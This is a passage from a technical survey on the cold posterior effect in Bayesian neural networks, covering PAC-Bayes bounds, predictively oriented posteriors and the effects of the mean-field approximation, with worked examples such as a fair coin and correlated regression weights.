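This differs from the failures constructed by Zhang and by Grünwald and Langford, where the posterior at T = 1 concentrated on hypotheses that fitted the training data too well. The classification failures depend on noisy labels, and curated photographs have very few. It is therefore consistent for warm temperatures to help in those constructions and for cold ones to help neural networks trained on curated photographs.

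Underfitting depends on the number of weights. Near a peak where U is roughly quadratic, a sampled network's total training loss exceeds the loss at the peak by about T/2 for each direction in weight space that the data determine well. In the one-weight example, the increase is 0.45 at T = 1 and 0.045 at T = 0.1. For a network with 50,000 training images and 10,000 such directions, the increase would be about 0.1 nats per image at T = 1 and 0.01 at T = 0.1. This matches Izmailov and colleagues' observation that their individual samples were worse than SGD solutions. Averaging the predictions of many samples can make up for the extra loss, and in their experiments it did so on ordinary test data but not on noisy images.

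### A PAC-Bayes bound that favours cold temperatures

The explanations so far change the model or the count of examples. Pitas and Arbel instead argued in 2022 that Bayes' rule never promised good predictions on new data from a finite sample, while a PAC-Bayes bound does and contains a free constant. They asked whether the right side of the general bound could be lowest at a data weight η = λ/n above one for a trained network. Their q is a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights with a width set by the curvature of the loss. With a single variance for all d weights, prior variance s² and total curvature c, summed over the weights and the training examples, the best variance is

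$$\sigma^2(\eta) = \left(\frac{\eta\,c}{d} + \frac{1}{s^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

Only the width of q changes with η. Pitas and Arbel centred the prior, like q, on the trained weights, and computed the bound on separate data to keep the prior independent of those data. The KL penalty therefore has no term for the distance between the means. With c/d = 100 and s² = 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.74 per weight at η = 1 to 2.95 at η = 100. Divided by η, these values become 0.74 and 0.03, so the KL contribution shrinks 25-fold. The training risk also falls, because samples from a narrower q stay closer to the trained weights. Only the moment term can stop the bound from continuing to fall as the temperature decreases.

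They first derived a formula for the moment term by treating the network as linear around its trained weights. As in the regression bound of Germain and colleagues, the derivation drops the training risk from the exponent. The formula is finite only for small η, and on a dataset of house prices that limit was far below one, so the formula could not describe cold posteriors. They then turned to an oracle bound, which depends on quantities that are unknown in practice. They used a large extra set of examples to approximate the true data distribution and estimated the moment term from random draws of weights and data.

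They tested this on three regression datasets (abalone, diamonds and house sales) using networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, and on the MNIST handwritten digits using a small convolutional network. Averaged over ten initialisations, the test log loss fell as η rose above one, until the networks were practically deterministic. The estimated bound followed the same curve, and a wider prior made the effect stronger in both. This confirms that their written definition of the effect has the direction reversed.

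The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Pitas and Arbel rescaled both curves, so the plots compare only their shapes and can't show how tight the bound is. They also did not bound the error of their random estimates. That error can be enormous for the moment term Ψ, which is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, because a few rare draws dominate the average. For example, if the exponent varies like a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 50, the true Ψ is 1,250, but an estimate from 100 draws would typically be about 120.

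The error also grows with η. In this Gaussian case, the true moment contribution Ψ/(ηn) rises in proportion to η, while the estimate levels off at the largest gap between true and training risk among the draws. An estimated bound would therefore keep falling as η grows even if the true bound turned upwards. Pitas and Arbel found that the bound always decreased on the house sales data, because the moment term grew much more slowly than the KL contribution fell. The moment term's slow growth may come from the networks or from the estimate, and their experiment does not show which.

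### When a bound can justify λ above n

A valid bound can favour a cold temperature if the loss varies little on new data. In the earlier bound for non-negative losses, the best temperature is T* = √(nM/(2K)), and the gap at that temperature is √(2KM/n). Here M is the largest expected squared loss of any network the prior covers, and K is the KL penalty plus ln(1/δ). T* is below one when M is less than 2K/n. Because T* equals M divided by the gap, the gap then exceeds M.

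Suppose there are 60,000 examples and K = 1,000, and every network has a loss of 0.01 nats on most examples and 5 nats on the small share it gets badly wrong.

| Share of bad mistakes | M | Best T | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.091 |
| 0.1% | 0.025 | 0.87 | 0.029 |
| 0.01% | 0.0026 | 0.28 | 0.009 |

The bound favours cooling only when bad mistakes are rarer than about one in 750. They might be that rare on carefully curated images, which would be a PAC-Bayes counterpart to Aitchison's point about clean labels.

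The condition applies to the networks in the prior as well as to the trained one. A Gaussian prior centred on zero puts almost all its mass on networks that classify badly, so M is large and the bound favours a warm temperature. A narrow prior around weights trained on other data comes much closer to meeting the condition. A valid certificate still requires clipping the loss or restricting the weights, as with any Gaussian prior.

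### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, used larger networks. They tested a 22-layer network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and house-number images, and a smaller network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They trained each network ten times, fitted a Laplace approximation with a more detailed covariance around each solution, chose the prior variance by marginal likelihood, and averaged the predictions of 100 draws.

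Test error fell quickly as the posterior cooled, then levelled off. The coldest posterior, practically a single trained network, was almost always the most accurate, so averaging over weights didn't improve accuracy. The best temperature for log loss was below, above or exactly one, depending on the dataset. Some randomness in the weights improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, but reduced accuracy on every dataset except FashionMNIST. Data augmentation on the two CIFAR datasets didn't change the pattern.

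The approximation probably explains the contrast with Izmailov and colleagues, whose average at T = 1 clearly beat single networks. Their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampling follows the curved shape of the posterior, while samples from a Gaussian around one solution can land where the real network performs badly. Narrowing the Gaussian avoids those regions.

In the same paper, Pitas and Arbel computed Catoni's exponential bound on the error rate, which needs no estimate of a moment term. With separate validation data and one variance for all the weights, the bound again followed the test error as the temperature changed. They had to fix the prior variance at 0.1, because maximising the marginal likelihood drove it almost to zero.

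They also questioned whether temperature corrects a wrong assumption about label noise. Laplace approximations around ten solutions had widely different test errors, even though the solutions themselves had similar training and test errors and the data, prior and η were the same. The label noise was identical in all ten, so it can't explain the differences. They point instead to the curvature around each solution. This shows that the best temperature also depends on the approximation, but label noise may still contribute.

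### Four priors and seven inference methods

Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of the prior from that of the approximation. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, all without augmentation. For every combination of dataset, method and prior, they varied the temperature T from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, applying it to both the likelihood and the prior. The priors were Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy, ordered roughly from least to most probability on very large weights.

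Two of the seven inference methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, were mean-field variational methods, and a third was a Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear around its solution. The other four were particle methods, which train several networks at once and push apart either their weights (two methods) or their predictions (two methods) so that the networks do not all find the same solution. Cheng and colleagues ran three random seeds per setting and included an SGD network for comparison.

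For a given method and dataset, the curves for accuracy, log loss and calibration were nearly the same under all four priors. A Cauchy prior, which has far heavier tails than a Gaussian, gave no consistent advantage over it. This limits the earlier finding by Fortuin and colleagues that heavy tails help when sampling. Their supplementary test with mean-field variational inference had also shown little sensitivity to the prior.

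The inference method mattered much more. Both mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, which Cheng and colleagues connect to errors in the mean-field approximation. The Laplace approximation gave good log loss but poor calibration. Among the particle methods, temperature had almost no effect on those that push weights apart and a slight effect on those that push predictions apart. Even at their best temperatures, the mean-field methods were the weakest overall, while the particle methods often matched or beat SGD.

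These runs used no augmentation, so it can't be necessary for a cold posterior effect in variational inference, whatever its role in the ResNet results of 2020. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature on validation data, and then compare simple priors. They kept the priors' settings fixed and lightly tuned other settings on validation accuracy, which may have hurt log loss and calibration. They tested no temperatures above one, so the experiment can't show whether a warm posterior would have helped any of the methods.

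## The view that the data term should change, not the weight

The views so far disagree about λ but accept the data term shared by the ELBO and the usual PAC-Bayes bound, which is the loss averaged over the posterior. Some authors argue that the data term should instead be the loss of the averaged prediction, because people usually predict with averaged probabilities. They consider changing λ a poor remedy.

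### The gap between the two losses

Write p_q(x) for the average probability that q gives to an observation x, which is E_q[p(x | w)]. For any positive number z, ln z ≤ z − 1. Setting z = p(x | w)/p_q(x) and averaging over q gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x \mid w)] - \ln p_q(x) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[p(x \mid w)]}{p_q(x)} - 1 = 0,$$

which rearranges to

$$-\ln p_q(x) \le \mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p(x \mid w)].$$

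This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The inequality holds for every observation, so it also holds for averages over the training set or over new data. The difference between the two sides is the Jensen gap, which is zero only if all the networks that can be drawn from q give x the same probability. In the cat example, the gap for the second photograph is 0.062.

An upper limit on the average loss is therefore also an upper limit on the loss of the average, but the q that minimises the average loss need not do well on the loss of the average. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, proves that the two true losses share a minimiser if and only if no average of the model's predictions beats the best single weight setting. Correct models and some wrong ones meet this condition. The average loss is linear in q, so putting all the probability on the best single setting always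 minimises it. As n grows, the KL penalty per example vanishes, and the posterior typically concentrates on that setting even if an average would predict better.

### A fair coin and two biased values

Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only 0.9 or 0.1 as the probability of heads, with equal prior probabilities. Each value has a loss of 0.105 nats on one face and 2.303 on the other, so both have a true risk of 1.204 nats. Every q therefore has the same true average loss, so none is better than another by that measure.

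The loss of the averaged prediction does depend on q. If q assigns probability a to the value 0.9, the averaged prediction gives heads a probability of 0.1 + 0.8a. An even mixture predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693, the lowest any predictor can achieve for a fair coin.

Bayes' rule doesn't give the even mixture. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 over 0.1 by 9, and each tail divides them by 9, so after D more heads than tails the odds are 9^D. After n tosses of a fair coin, D has a standard deviation of √n. After 100 tosses, D is exactly zero in only about 8% of datasets. In the rest, the posterior favours one value by at least 81 to 1, and its expected loss on the next toss is at least 1.16. More tosses make the posterior more confident, although which value it favours is due to chance.

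Tempering changes the odds to 9^(ηD). If η is fixed, the same problem appears at a larger n. With 10,000 tosses, a typical D is 100. The odds are then 3.5 billion to 1 at η = 0.1, 9 to 1 at η = 0.01 (which is 1/√n), and 1.25 to 1 at η = 0.001. The odds stay close to even only if η is far below 1/√n, so λ must be far below the √n that theorists often use.

Such a small η still fails if the true probability of heads is 0.6. The best mixture then gives 0.9 a probability of 0.625. In 10,000 tosses, heads outnumber tails by about 2,000, so the odds in favor of 0.9 at η = 0.001 are 81 to 1. λ would have to be 1.16 to produce the best mixture, so that all the tosses together count as about one. For a true probability of 0.8, λ would have to be 1.48.

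In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen use a similar example in which the model allows only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If the true probability is 0.6, the worse value, 0.2, wins in about 10% of samples of 50 tosses. If the true probability is 0.8, so that the model is correct, 0.2 wins in about 2 samples in 100,000.

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), a paper on choosing between evolutionary trees, calls this the fair-coin paradox. It points out that strong support for the worse model arises only when the two models err in opposite directions. If the models instead put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.42, the posterior correctly settles on 0.42. This agrees with Masegosa's condition, since no mixture of 0.4 and 0.42 predicts a fair coin better than 0.42 alone.

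### A variance term and a multi-sample bound

Masegosa's remedy is a tighter form of Jensen's inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[-\ln p_q(x)] \le \mathbb{E}_q[R(w)] - V(q), \qquad V(q) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[(p(x \mid w) - p_q(x))^2\right]}{2\max_w p(x \mid w)^2}\right].$$

V(q) measures how much the networks disagree, so minimising the right side favours a q whose networks fit well individually and differ from one another. The variance equals the average of p(x | w)² − p(x | w)p(x | w′) over two independent draws w and w′, so the right side is the expected loss of a pair of networks, and the general PAC-Bayes theorem applies to it. The resulting objective is the shared objective minus V(q) computed on the training data. The inequality requires an upper limit on p(x | w), which a classifier satisfies automatically and a Gaussian model satisfies only if its noise variance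 can't approach zero.

Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, put the average inside the logarithm but take it over only m draws from q:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{w_1,\dots,w_m \sim q}\!\left[\ln \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m p(x_i \mid w_j)\right] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)}{\eta n}.$$

At m = 1 this is the shared objective. As m grows, the data term falls and approaches the loss of the average. In the coin example, two draws from the even mixture are equally likely to match, giving a loss of 1.204, or differ, giving a loss of 0.693. The expected loss is 0.949 with two draws and 0.729 with ten.

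The two middle columns of the table give the data term for a fair coin with unlimited tosses. The last column gives the minimiser of each objective at λ = n after 55 heads in 100 tosses.

| Data term | All probability on one value | Even mixture | Probability of the value 0.9 after 55 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ELBO) | 1.204 | 1.204 | above 0.999 |
| Masegosa's bound | 1.204 | 1.105 | 0.76 |
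| Masegosa's tighter version | 1.204 | 0.992 | 0.78 |
| Two draws (m = 2) | 1.204 | 0.949 | 0.61 |
| Loss of the average | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.56 |

The even mixture is the best choice under every alternative in the long run, but the five extra heads affect Masegosa's bounds more strongly. The tighter version is closer to the true loss at the even mixture, but it gives a slightly worse answer here because it is flatter around its minimum.

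### Experiments with the two bounds

Masegosa trained small networks with mean-field Gaussians on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, either to classify an image or to predict its bottom half from its top half. The variance term improved test log loss over standard variational inference, and the tighter version improved it further. The exception was CIFAR-10 classification, where no variational method beat a single network trained to the most probable weights.

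The best results came from small ensembles trained together with the variance term. All members started from the same weights and trained on the same minibatches, so without that term they would have remained identical. The improvement therefore came from the term, not from random differences between members.

Morningstar and colleagues built three regression problems with 10,000 training points and gave each a model that was wrong in a known way. In one, the assumed noise was too small; in another, the real noise varied with the input; and in the last, the data followed two branches. The table shows the KL divergence between the true distribution and the predictions.

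| Problem | ELBO | Masegosa's tighter bound | Multi-sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise too small | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise varies with input | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Two branches | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

Replacing the single Gaussian q with a more flexible mixture of Gaussians didn't help the ELBO. Its divergence on the two-branch data was still 14.19, compared with 0.63 for the multi-sample bound. The single Gaussian was enough to produce two-branched predictions, since the network can turn one peak in weight space into two separate groups of outputs.

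These problems exaggerate the new objective's advantage, because a better likelihood would also solve them. Someone who estimated the noise variance, or fitted a model with two branches, could keep the ELBO. Morningstar and colleagues confirm that all the objectives do well once the likelihood has two components. They argue for changing the objective because people often don't know how their model is wrong, and because mixture models are hard to fit.

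On image completion, the gains from larger m came quickly, then levelled off or reversed as m approached the minibatch size. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that noisier gradients and a larger moment term caused this. The moment term grows because m independent draws have m times the KL divergence of one draw, so the proof must use the general theorem with λ = ηmn to keep KL/(ηn) in the objective. For a loss between 0 and C, the moment term then contributes ηmC²/8. At η = 1, this contribution doesn't shrink with n and is m times the floor for the ELBO. The multi-sample bound therefore improves the training objective without making Bayes' weight easier to certify.

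Däubener, Damm and Fischer (2025), in *ELBO, regularized maximum likelihood, and their common one-sample approximation*, point out that the two objectives are indistinguishable in the most common training code, which draws the weights once per step. With one draw, the average of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the average. This value is an unbiased estimate of the average loss but on average overestimates the loss of the averaged prediction, so training with one draw per step maximises the ELBO in expectation. The two objectives differ in practice only when the code uses several draws per step.

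Däubener and colleagues report that averaging inside the logarithm then increases the variance of the predictions. In their experiments, this improved results for misspecified models, resistance to adversarial inputs and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Papers that appear to use the same objective can therefore reach different conclusions if their code averages the draws differently.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

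In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie and colleagues drop the approximations and minimise the loss of the average itself over all distributions q:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln p_q(x_i) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)}{\lambda}.$$

They call the minimiser the predictively oriented (PrO) posterior. They also allow scores other than log loss, provided the true distribution has the best expected score.

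Javeed, Kouri and colleagues (2026), in *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference*, derive a form of the minimiser that shows how it works:

$$q(w) \propto p(w)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p(x_i \mid w)}{p_q(x_i)}\right).$$

This formula has a ratio where the Gibbs posterior has ln p(x_i | w). A weight setting gains probability when it predicts an observation better than the current average does. Suppose q gives probability 0.9 to the value 0.9 and probability 0.1 to the value 0.1, so that it predicts heads with probability 0.82. For equal numbers of heads and tails, the average ratio is 0.83 for the value 0.9 and 2.56 for the value 0.1, so the value 0.1 gains probability. The average ratios are equal only at the even mixture. An observation that has zero probability under a setting adds zero to the sum and doesn't eliminate the setting, whereas under Bayes'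 rule it eliminates the setting at every temperature, as in Birgé's example with uniform distributions.

McLatchie and colleagues compare the PrO posterior with the Gibbs posterior for the same score, using a λ that grows like √n up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem has three cases:

- If some mixture of the model's distributions equals the truth, as with the fair coin, the PrO predictions converge to the truth at a rate of about log n/√n.
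- If no mixture equals the truth but some mixture beats the best single setting, the predictions converge to those of the best mixture. For large enough n, their expected error is strictly lower than the Gibbs posterior's.
- If the model is correct, the expected error exceeds the Gibbs posterior's by at most a term of order log n/√n.

They also prove that q converges to the best mixing distribution when a mixture can equal the truth and further conditions hold. q therefore keeps some spread however much data arrives. McLatchie and colleagues describe the probability of a setting as the share of the data that it describes best. In the coin example, a probability of one half on each value means that each value best describes half of the data, not that one of them is believed to be true.

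The theorem for log loss requires every possible mixture's training loss to be close to its true loss at once. For a network that can fit random labels, some q has a tiny training loss and a large true loss, so this condition fails at practical sample sizes. The theorem's λ comes from the same trade-off as in ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds, so changing the data term doesn't remove the need to choose a weight. But the choice may matter less. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, lowering λ from 100 to 10 changes the Gibbs posterior's odds for the value 0.9 from 3.5 billion:1 to 9:1, while the PrO posterior's probability for 0.9 only moves from 0.56 to 0.55.

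### Examples from golf to galaxies

The clearest example from McLatchie and colleagues is a classification task on a square. Points always have label 0 in the top-left quadrant and label 1 in the bottom-right, while labels in the other two quadrants are fair coin flips. A logistic classifier can draw only one straight boundary. Averaging a classifier that splits the square vertically with one that splits it horizontally gives the right probabilities everywhere, because the two agree in the first two quadrants and disagree in the others. With 1,000 points, the Bayesian posterior concentrated on a single diagonal boundary and was overconfident in the coin-flip quadrants. The PrO posterior came close to the true probabilities.

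They also fitted a logistic regression to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, with distance to the hole as the only input. The Bayesian posterior for the effect of distance was narrow with one peak, while the PrO posterior had two. McLatchie and colleagues suggest there may be two groups of golfers. The two peaks show that no single logistic curve fits well, but they could also arise because the success rate follows a curve of a different shape.

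In a larger test, a regression predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness at several wavelengths. Most redshifts were low, with a long tail of high ones that a Gaussian regression can't reproduce. The Bayesian prediction intervals contained too few of the observations at nominal levels above 90%. The PrO intervals had much better coverage, and the PrO predictions had lower log loss in ten-fold cross-validation. The regression had 21 parameters, so this result is weak evidence about networks with millions.

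Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, extend the method to Gaussian processes, which are prior distributions over whole functions. The objective is then defined over distributions on an infinite-dimensional space, but they prove that it is enough to optimise the joint distribution of the function's values at the n training inputs, because the training predictions depend only on those values. The prior then determines the distribution of the rest of the function given those values. For large datasets, they instead optimise the distribution of the function's values at a smaller set of chosen points.

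In their example, a hidden coin flip decides which of two functions generates each observation. The ordinary posterior concentrates on a compromise function between the two, where there may be no data, while the PrO posterior keeps both functions. Earlier methods had optimised the predictions of Gaussian processes directly but restricted q to a Gaussian, which can't put separate peaks on separate functions.

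### Costs of changing the data term

The PrO posterior lacks the coherence of Bayes' rule. Suppose the coin in the example lands heads once and tails once, and the objective is the total loss plus the KL penalty. Analysing both tosses together gives the value 0.9 a probability of 0.50. Analysing the head first, and using the result as the prior for the tail, gives 0.43, while the opposite order gives 0.57. Bayes' rule gives 0.50 every time. Anyone who learns from a stream of observations must therefore reanalyse all the data whenever new data arrive, which is a serious drawback.

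Computation is also harder. The formula from Javeed and colleagues contains p_q on the right side, so evaluating the density of q at a point requires first solving for p_q. They reduce the search to one unknown per observation, whatever the number of weights, and provide checks on the accuracy of a numerical solution. But each step still needs an integral over all the weights, the obstacle that led to variational inference. McLatchie and colleagues instead simulate a group of interacting parameter settings, called particles, but say that simple versions are infeasible in high dimensions.

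In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie and colleagues found a more convenient approximation. They sample m settings jointly, from a density proportional to

$$\prod_{j=1}^m p(w_j)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m p(x_i \mid w_j)\right).$$

Standard samplers can target this density directly. At m = 1 it is the ordinary tempered posterior. In the coin example with two settings, 55 heads in 100 tosses and λ = 100, one setting of each kind is more than 10³⁵ times as probable as two copies of 0.9.

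The KL divergence from the exact PrO posterior to the distribution of a single particle is at most a constant times λ/m, and the bound on predictive error gains a term of order 1/m. With n = 60,000 examples and λ = √n ≈ 245, keeping λ/m below one half requires about m = 500 particles. For a neural network, each particle is a complete copy of the weights.

Variational approximations need less computation but lose the guarantees. McLatchie and colleagues prove that the PrO posterior beats the Gibbs posterior when q ranges over all distributions, and they state that the result doesn't extend to a restricted family. Methods such as those of Masegosa and of Morningstar and colleagues have their own PAC-Bayes bounds, but these don't establish that the trained q predicts better than the Bayesian posterior. For neural networks, the evidence that it does is experimental.

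Changing the data term also gains little when the model is nearly right. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and 90 of 100 tosses are heads, Bayes' rule gives the value 0.9 almost all the probability. The PrO posterior at λ = n gives it probability 0.993, and its loss on the next toss is about 0.0002 nats higher than the Bayes posterior's.

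## Is the restricted variational family the reason to change the weight?

Replacing the data term gives up the Bayesian posterior as the goal. A more conservative explanation of cold temperatures keeps that goal. T = 1 may be right for the exact posterior but wrong for the simpler distribution that variational inference fits to it. Some network experiments support this explanation. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, cooling helped the mean-field methods a great deal and the particle methods hardly at all. But Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling helped even with a sampler, which isn't limited to a restricted family, so the restriction can't explain every case.

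### Two correlated weights

Take a linear regression with two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, and give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose nine measurements, all at the input (1, 1), average exactly 1. They carry information about the sum w₁ + w₂ and none about the difference. The precision matrix of the posterior, which is the inverse of its covariance, is

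$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 9\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum of the two weights has posterior mean 0.947 and variance 0.105. The weights have a correlation of −0.9, so each is uncertain although their sum is well determined.

A mean-field q has no correlations. The part of its KL divergence to the posterior that depends on the two variances is

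$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(10\,s_1^2 + 10\,s_2^2 - \ln s_1^2 - \ln s_2^2\right),$$

which is smallest when both variances are 1/10. In general, the mean-field variance of a weight is one divided by its diagonal entry in Λ, which is the variance it would have if all the other weights were known. The mean of q equals the exact mean.

| Variance of | Exact posterior | Mean-field q |
|---|---|---|
| one weight | 0.526 | 0.1 |
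| the prediction at (1, 1) | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| the prediction at (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 |

Textbooks warn that mean-field approximations underestimate variance. That is true here for the weights and for an input unlike the training data, but at the training input the variance is nearly twice too large. James Odgers and colleagues prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this happens in every linear regression with a correct likelihood and a prior of equal variance s² on all weights. Averaged over the n training inputs, with noise variance σ²,

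$$\text{mean-field variance} - \text{exact variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n s^2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \operatorname{tr}S\right),$$

where Σ is the exact covariance of the weights, S is the mean-field one, and the trace adds up the variances of all the weights. In the example, the right side is (1.053 − 0.2)/9 = 0.095, which is the difference between 0.2 and 0.105.

The proof uses the fact that ΛΣ and ΛS have the same trace, the number of weights. Λ is the sum of a data part and a prior part, so each trace is the sum of a data term and a prior term. A q that is too narrow overall has a smaller prior term, so it must have a larger data term, which is the predictive variance on the training inputs.

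### Cooling and tempering the approximation

Cooling the posterior to T = 0.526 corrects the variance at (1, 1). It multiplies both mean-field variances by 0.526, which lowers the predictive variance from 0.2 to 0.105. The mean stays at 0.947 because cooling doesn't move the posterior's peak.

Tempering divides only the log-likelihood by T. The diagonal entries of Λ become 1 + 9/T, so T = 0.5 gives the right variance. But it also weakens the prior relative to the data, which moves the prediction from 0.947 to 0.973, closer to the raw average of the measurements. Changing λ in the shared objective is tempering, so adjusting λ alone can't correct the variance without also shifting the mean.

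Neither version gives a single temperature that suits every purpose. At (1, −1) the mean-field variance is ten times too small, so correcting it takes T = 10. Odgers and colleagues prove that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance always averages one over the principal directions of the posterior. Here the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1. Any cold temperature that corrects predictions on familiar inputs makes predictions on unfamiliar ones more overconfident.

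### Many weights and one informative direction

The error grows with the number of weights P. Suppose all nine inputs have the entry 1/√P in every position, so that each has length 1. The exact predictive variance at this input is then 0.1 for every P. But the data add only 9/P to each weight's prior precision of 1, so the mean-field predictive variance is 1/(1 + 9/P).

| P | Mean-field variance at the training input | T that corrects it | T that corrects an input at right angles to it |
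|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 0.780 | 0.13 | 1.28 |
| 1,024 | 0.991 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

With 1,024 weights, q is almost as uncertain as the prior about a point measured nine times. Odgers and colleagues claim that q's uncertainty approaches the prior's as the number of weights P grows, for inputs that are multiples of the all-ones vector, whose length also grows with P. The claim is wrong for those inputs, because the data precision of each weight stays fixed and the mean-field variance levels off at a fixed fraction of the prior's. Their proof implicitly assumes that the information in the data direction stays constant, which is true for inputs of length 1.

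Their simulations at P = 1,024 agree with the table. At T = 1, the mean-field predictions had a much worse test log loss than those of the single most probable weight vector. Lowering T too far raised the loss only slightly, because the exact variance was much closer to zero than to the prior's value.

They also fitted regressions with 500 basis functions to standard datasets and looked for the temperature at which mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones. This temperature was below one for the training inputs and for similar test inputs. For inputs held out from one end of a feature's range, it was higher, often above one.

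Their test on neural networks is preliminary. They trained two networks with IVON on points from a sine curve, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider uncertainty bands than the one with 16. Nobody computed the exact posterior of either network, so some of the extra width may be correct.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

In linear regression, mean-field inference at least recovers the mean. A network multiplies the weights of successive layers, and then it can lose the mean too. Consider a network with one input, M hidden units and no nonlinearity, whose output is

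$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{m=1}^M b_m a_m\,x,$$

with standard Gaussian priors on all the weights. Training needs to give it an average slope of w.

- A mean-field q can do this only by shifting the means of the weights. The KL penalty for the shift is half the sum of their squares, and the smallest sum that produces the slope costs √M·|w| nats.
- A q with correlations can instead leave every mean at zero and give each pair aₘ, bₘ a correlation of w/√M. The total cost is about w²/2 nats at any width.

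For a slope of 1 and 10,000 hidden units, the KL is 100 nats with independent weights and half a nat with correlated ones. The gain from fitting a fixed dataset is limited, so beyond some width a mean-field q gets a higher ELBO by not fitting the data at all.

In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove that as a network's width grows with the data fixed, the predictions of the best mean-field q converge to those of the prior. The exact posterior converges to a Gaussian process that does fit the data. Their proof covers networks of any depth with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function (φ(−z) = −φ(z)), such as tanh.

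1. The average output can differ from the prior's by at most a constant times a power of the KL penalty, divided by √M. For odd activations, a hidden unit whose incoming weights all have mean zero has an average output of zero, so only shifted means can help.
2. The best q has an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its KL penalty is therefore no larger than the improvement in expected log-likelihood, which has a limit that doesn't depend on M.
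3. The predictions at the training inputs therefore approach the prior's, the improvement in fit vanishes, and the KL penalty goes to zero with it.

In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the average prediction of networks wider than about 1,000 units was within 0.01 of the prior's. On several small regression datasets with tanh networks, test error rose steadily with width.

The theorem itself has little bearing on networks of ordinary size. With one hidden layer, it requires a width much larger than n², which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples. It also fails for ReLU, the most common activation, whose average output under the prior is positive and depends on the input. Shifting every output weight by 1/√M therefore changes the average function but raises the KL by only half a nat in total. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that a ReLU network still fits at any width.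 On the other datasets they tried, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit worse, though not always because q was approaching the prior. They suggest that people who scale down the KL penalty may be undoing this over-regularisation.

### Temperatures that fall with width

If the penalty for fitting the data grows with the network's width M, a temperature T that shrinks with M might offset it. Zhang and Randrianarisoa worked out how fast T must shrink in linear networks with one hidden layer, d standardised inputs and known noise variance σ², using T = τ/Mᶜ for constants τ and c.

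Let R be the vector of least-squares coefficients and w the slope vector that the means of q produce. Producing w costs at least T√(dM)·|w|, and it improves the expected log-likelihood by at most (n/σ²)|R||w|. All the means are therefore zero unless

$$T < \frac{n\,|R|}{\sigma^2\sqrt{d}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

The mean responds to the data only when T shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M. Even then, a single hidden unit produces the whole mean, and the others return to the prior mean of zero.

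The variance requires T to shrink faster. All M units contribute to the variance, and the data affect each unit's variance only through the ratio n/(σ²MT). That ratio vanishes as the network widens unless T shrinks at least as fast as 1/M. With T that small, the mean moves past the exact posterior mean to the least-squares fit, as if there were no prior.

Their simulated dataset had 40 examples, two inputs and a noise variance of 20. These are the limits for the prediction at one test input:

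| Temperature | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| c = 1/2, with τ chosen to match the mean | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| c between 1/2 and 1 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| c = 1, with τ chosen to match the variance | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| c above 1 | 2.05 | 0 |
| Exact posterior at T = 1 | 1.03 | 0.25 |

No schedule of this form recovers both numbers in the last row. How much this matters depends on the data. The exact mean is the least-squares prediction multiplied by n/(n + dσ²), and this factor is one half in this very noisy example. With a noise variance of 1, the factor would be 0.95, and a schedule with c = 1 would come close to both numbers.

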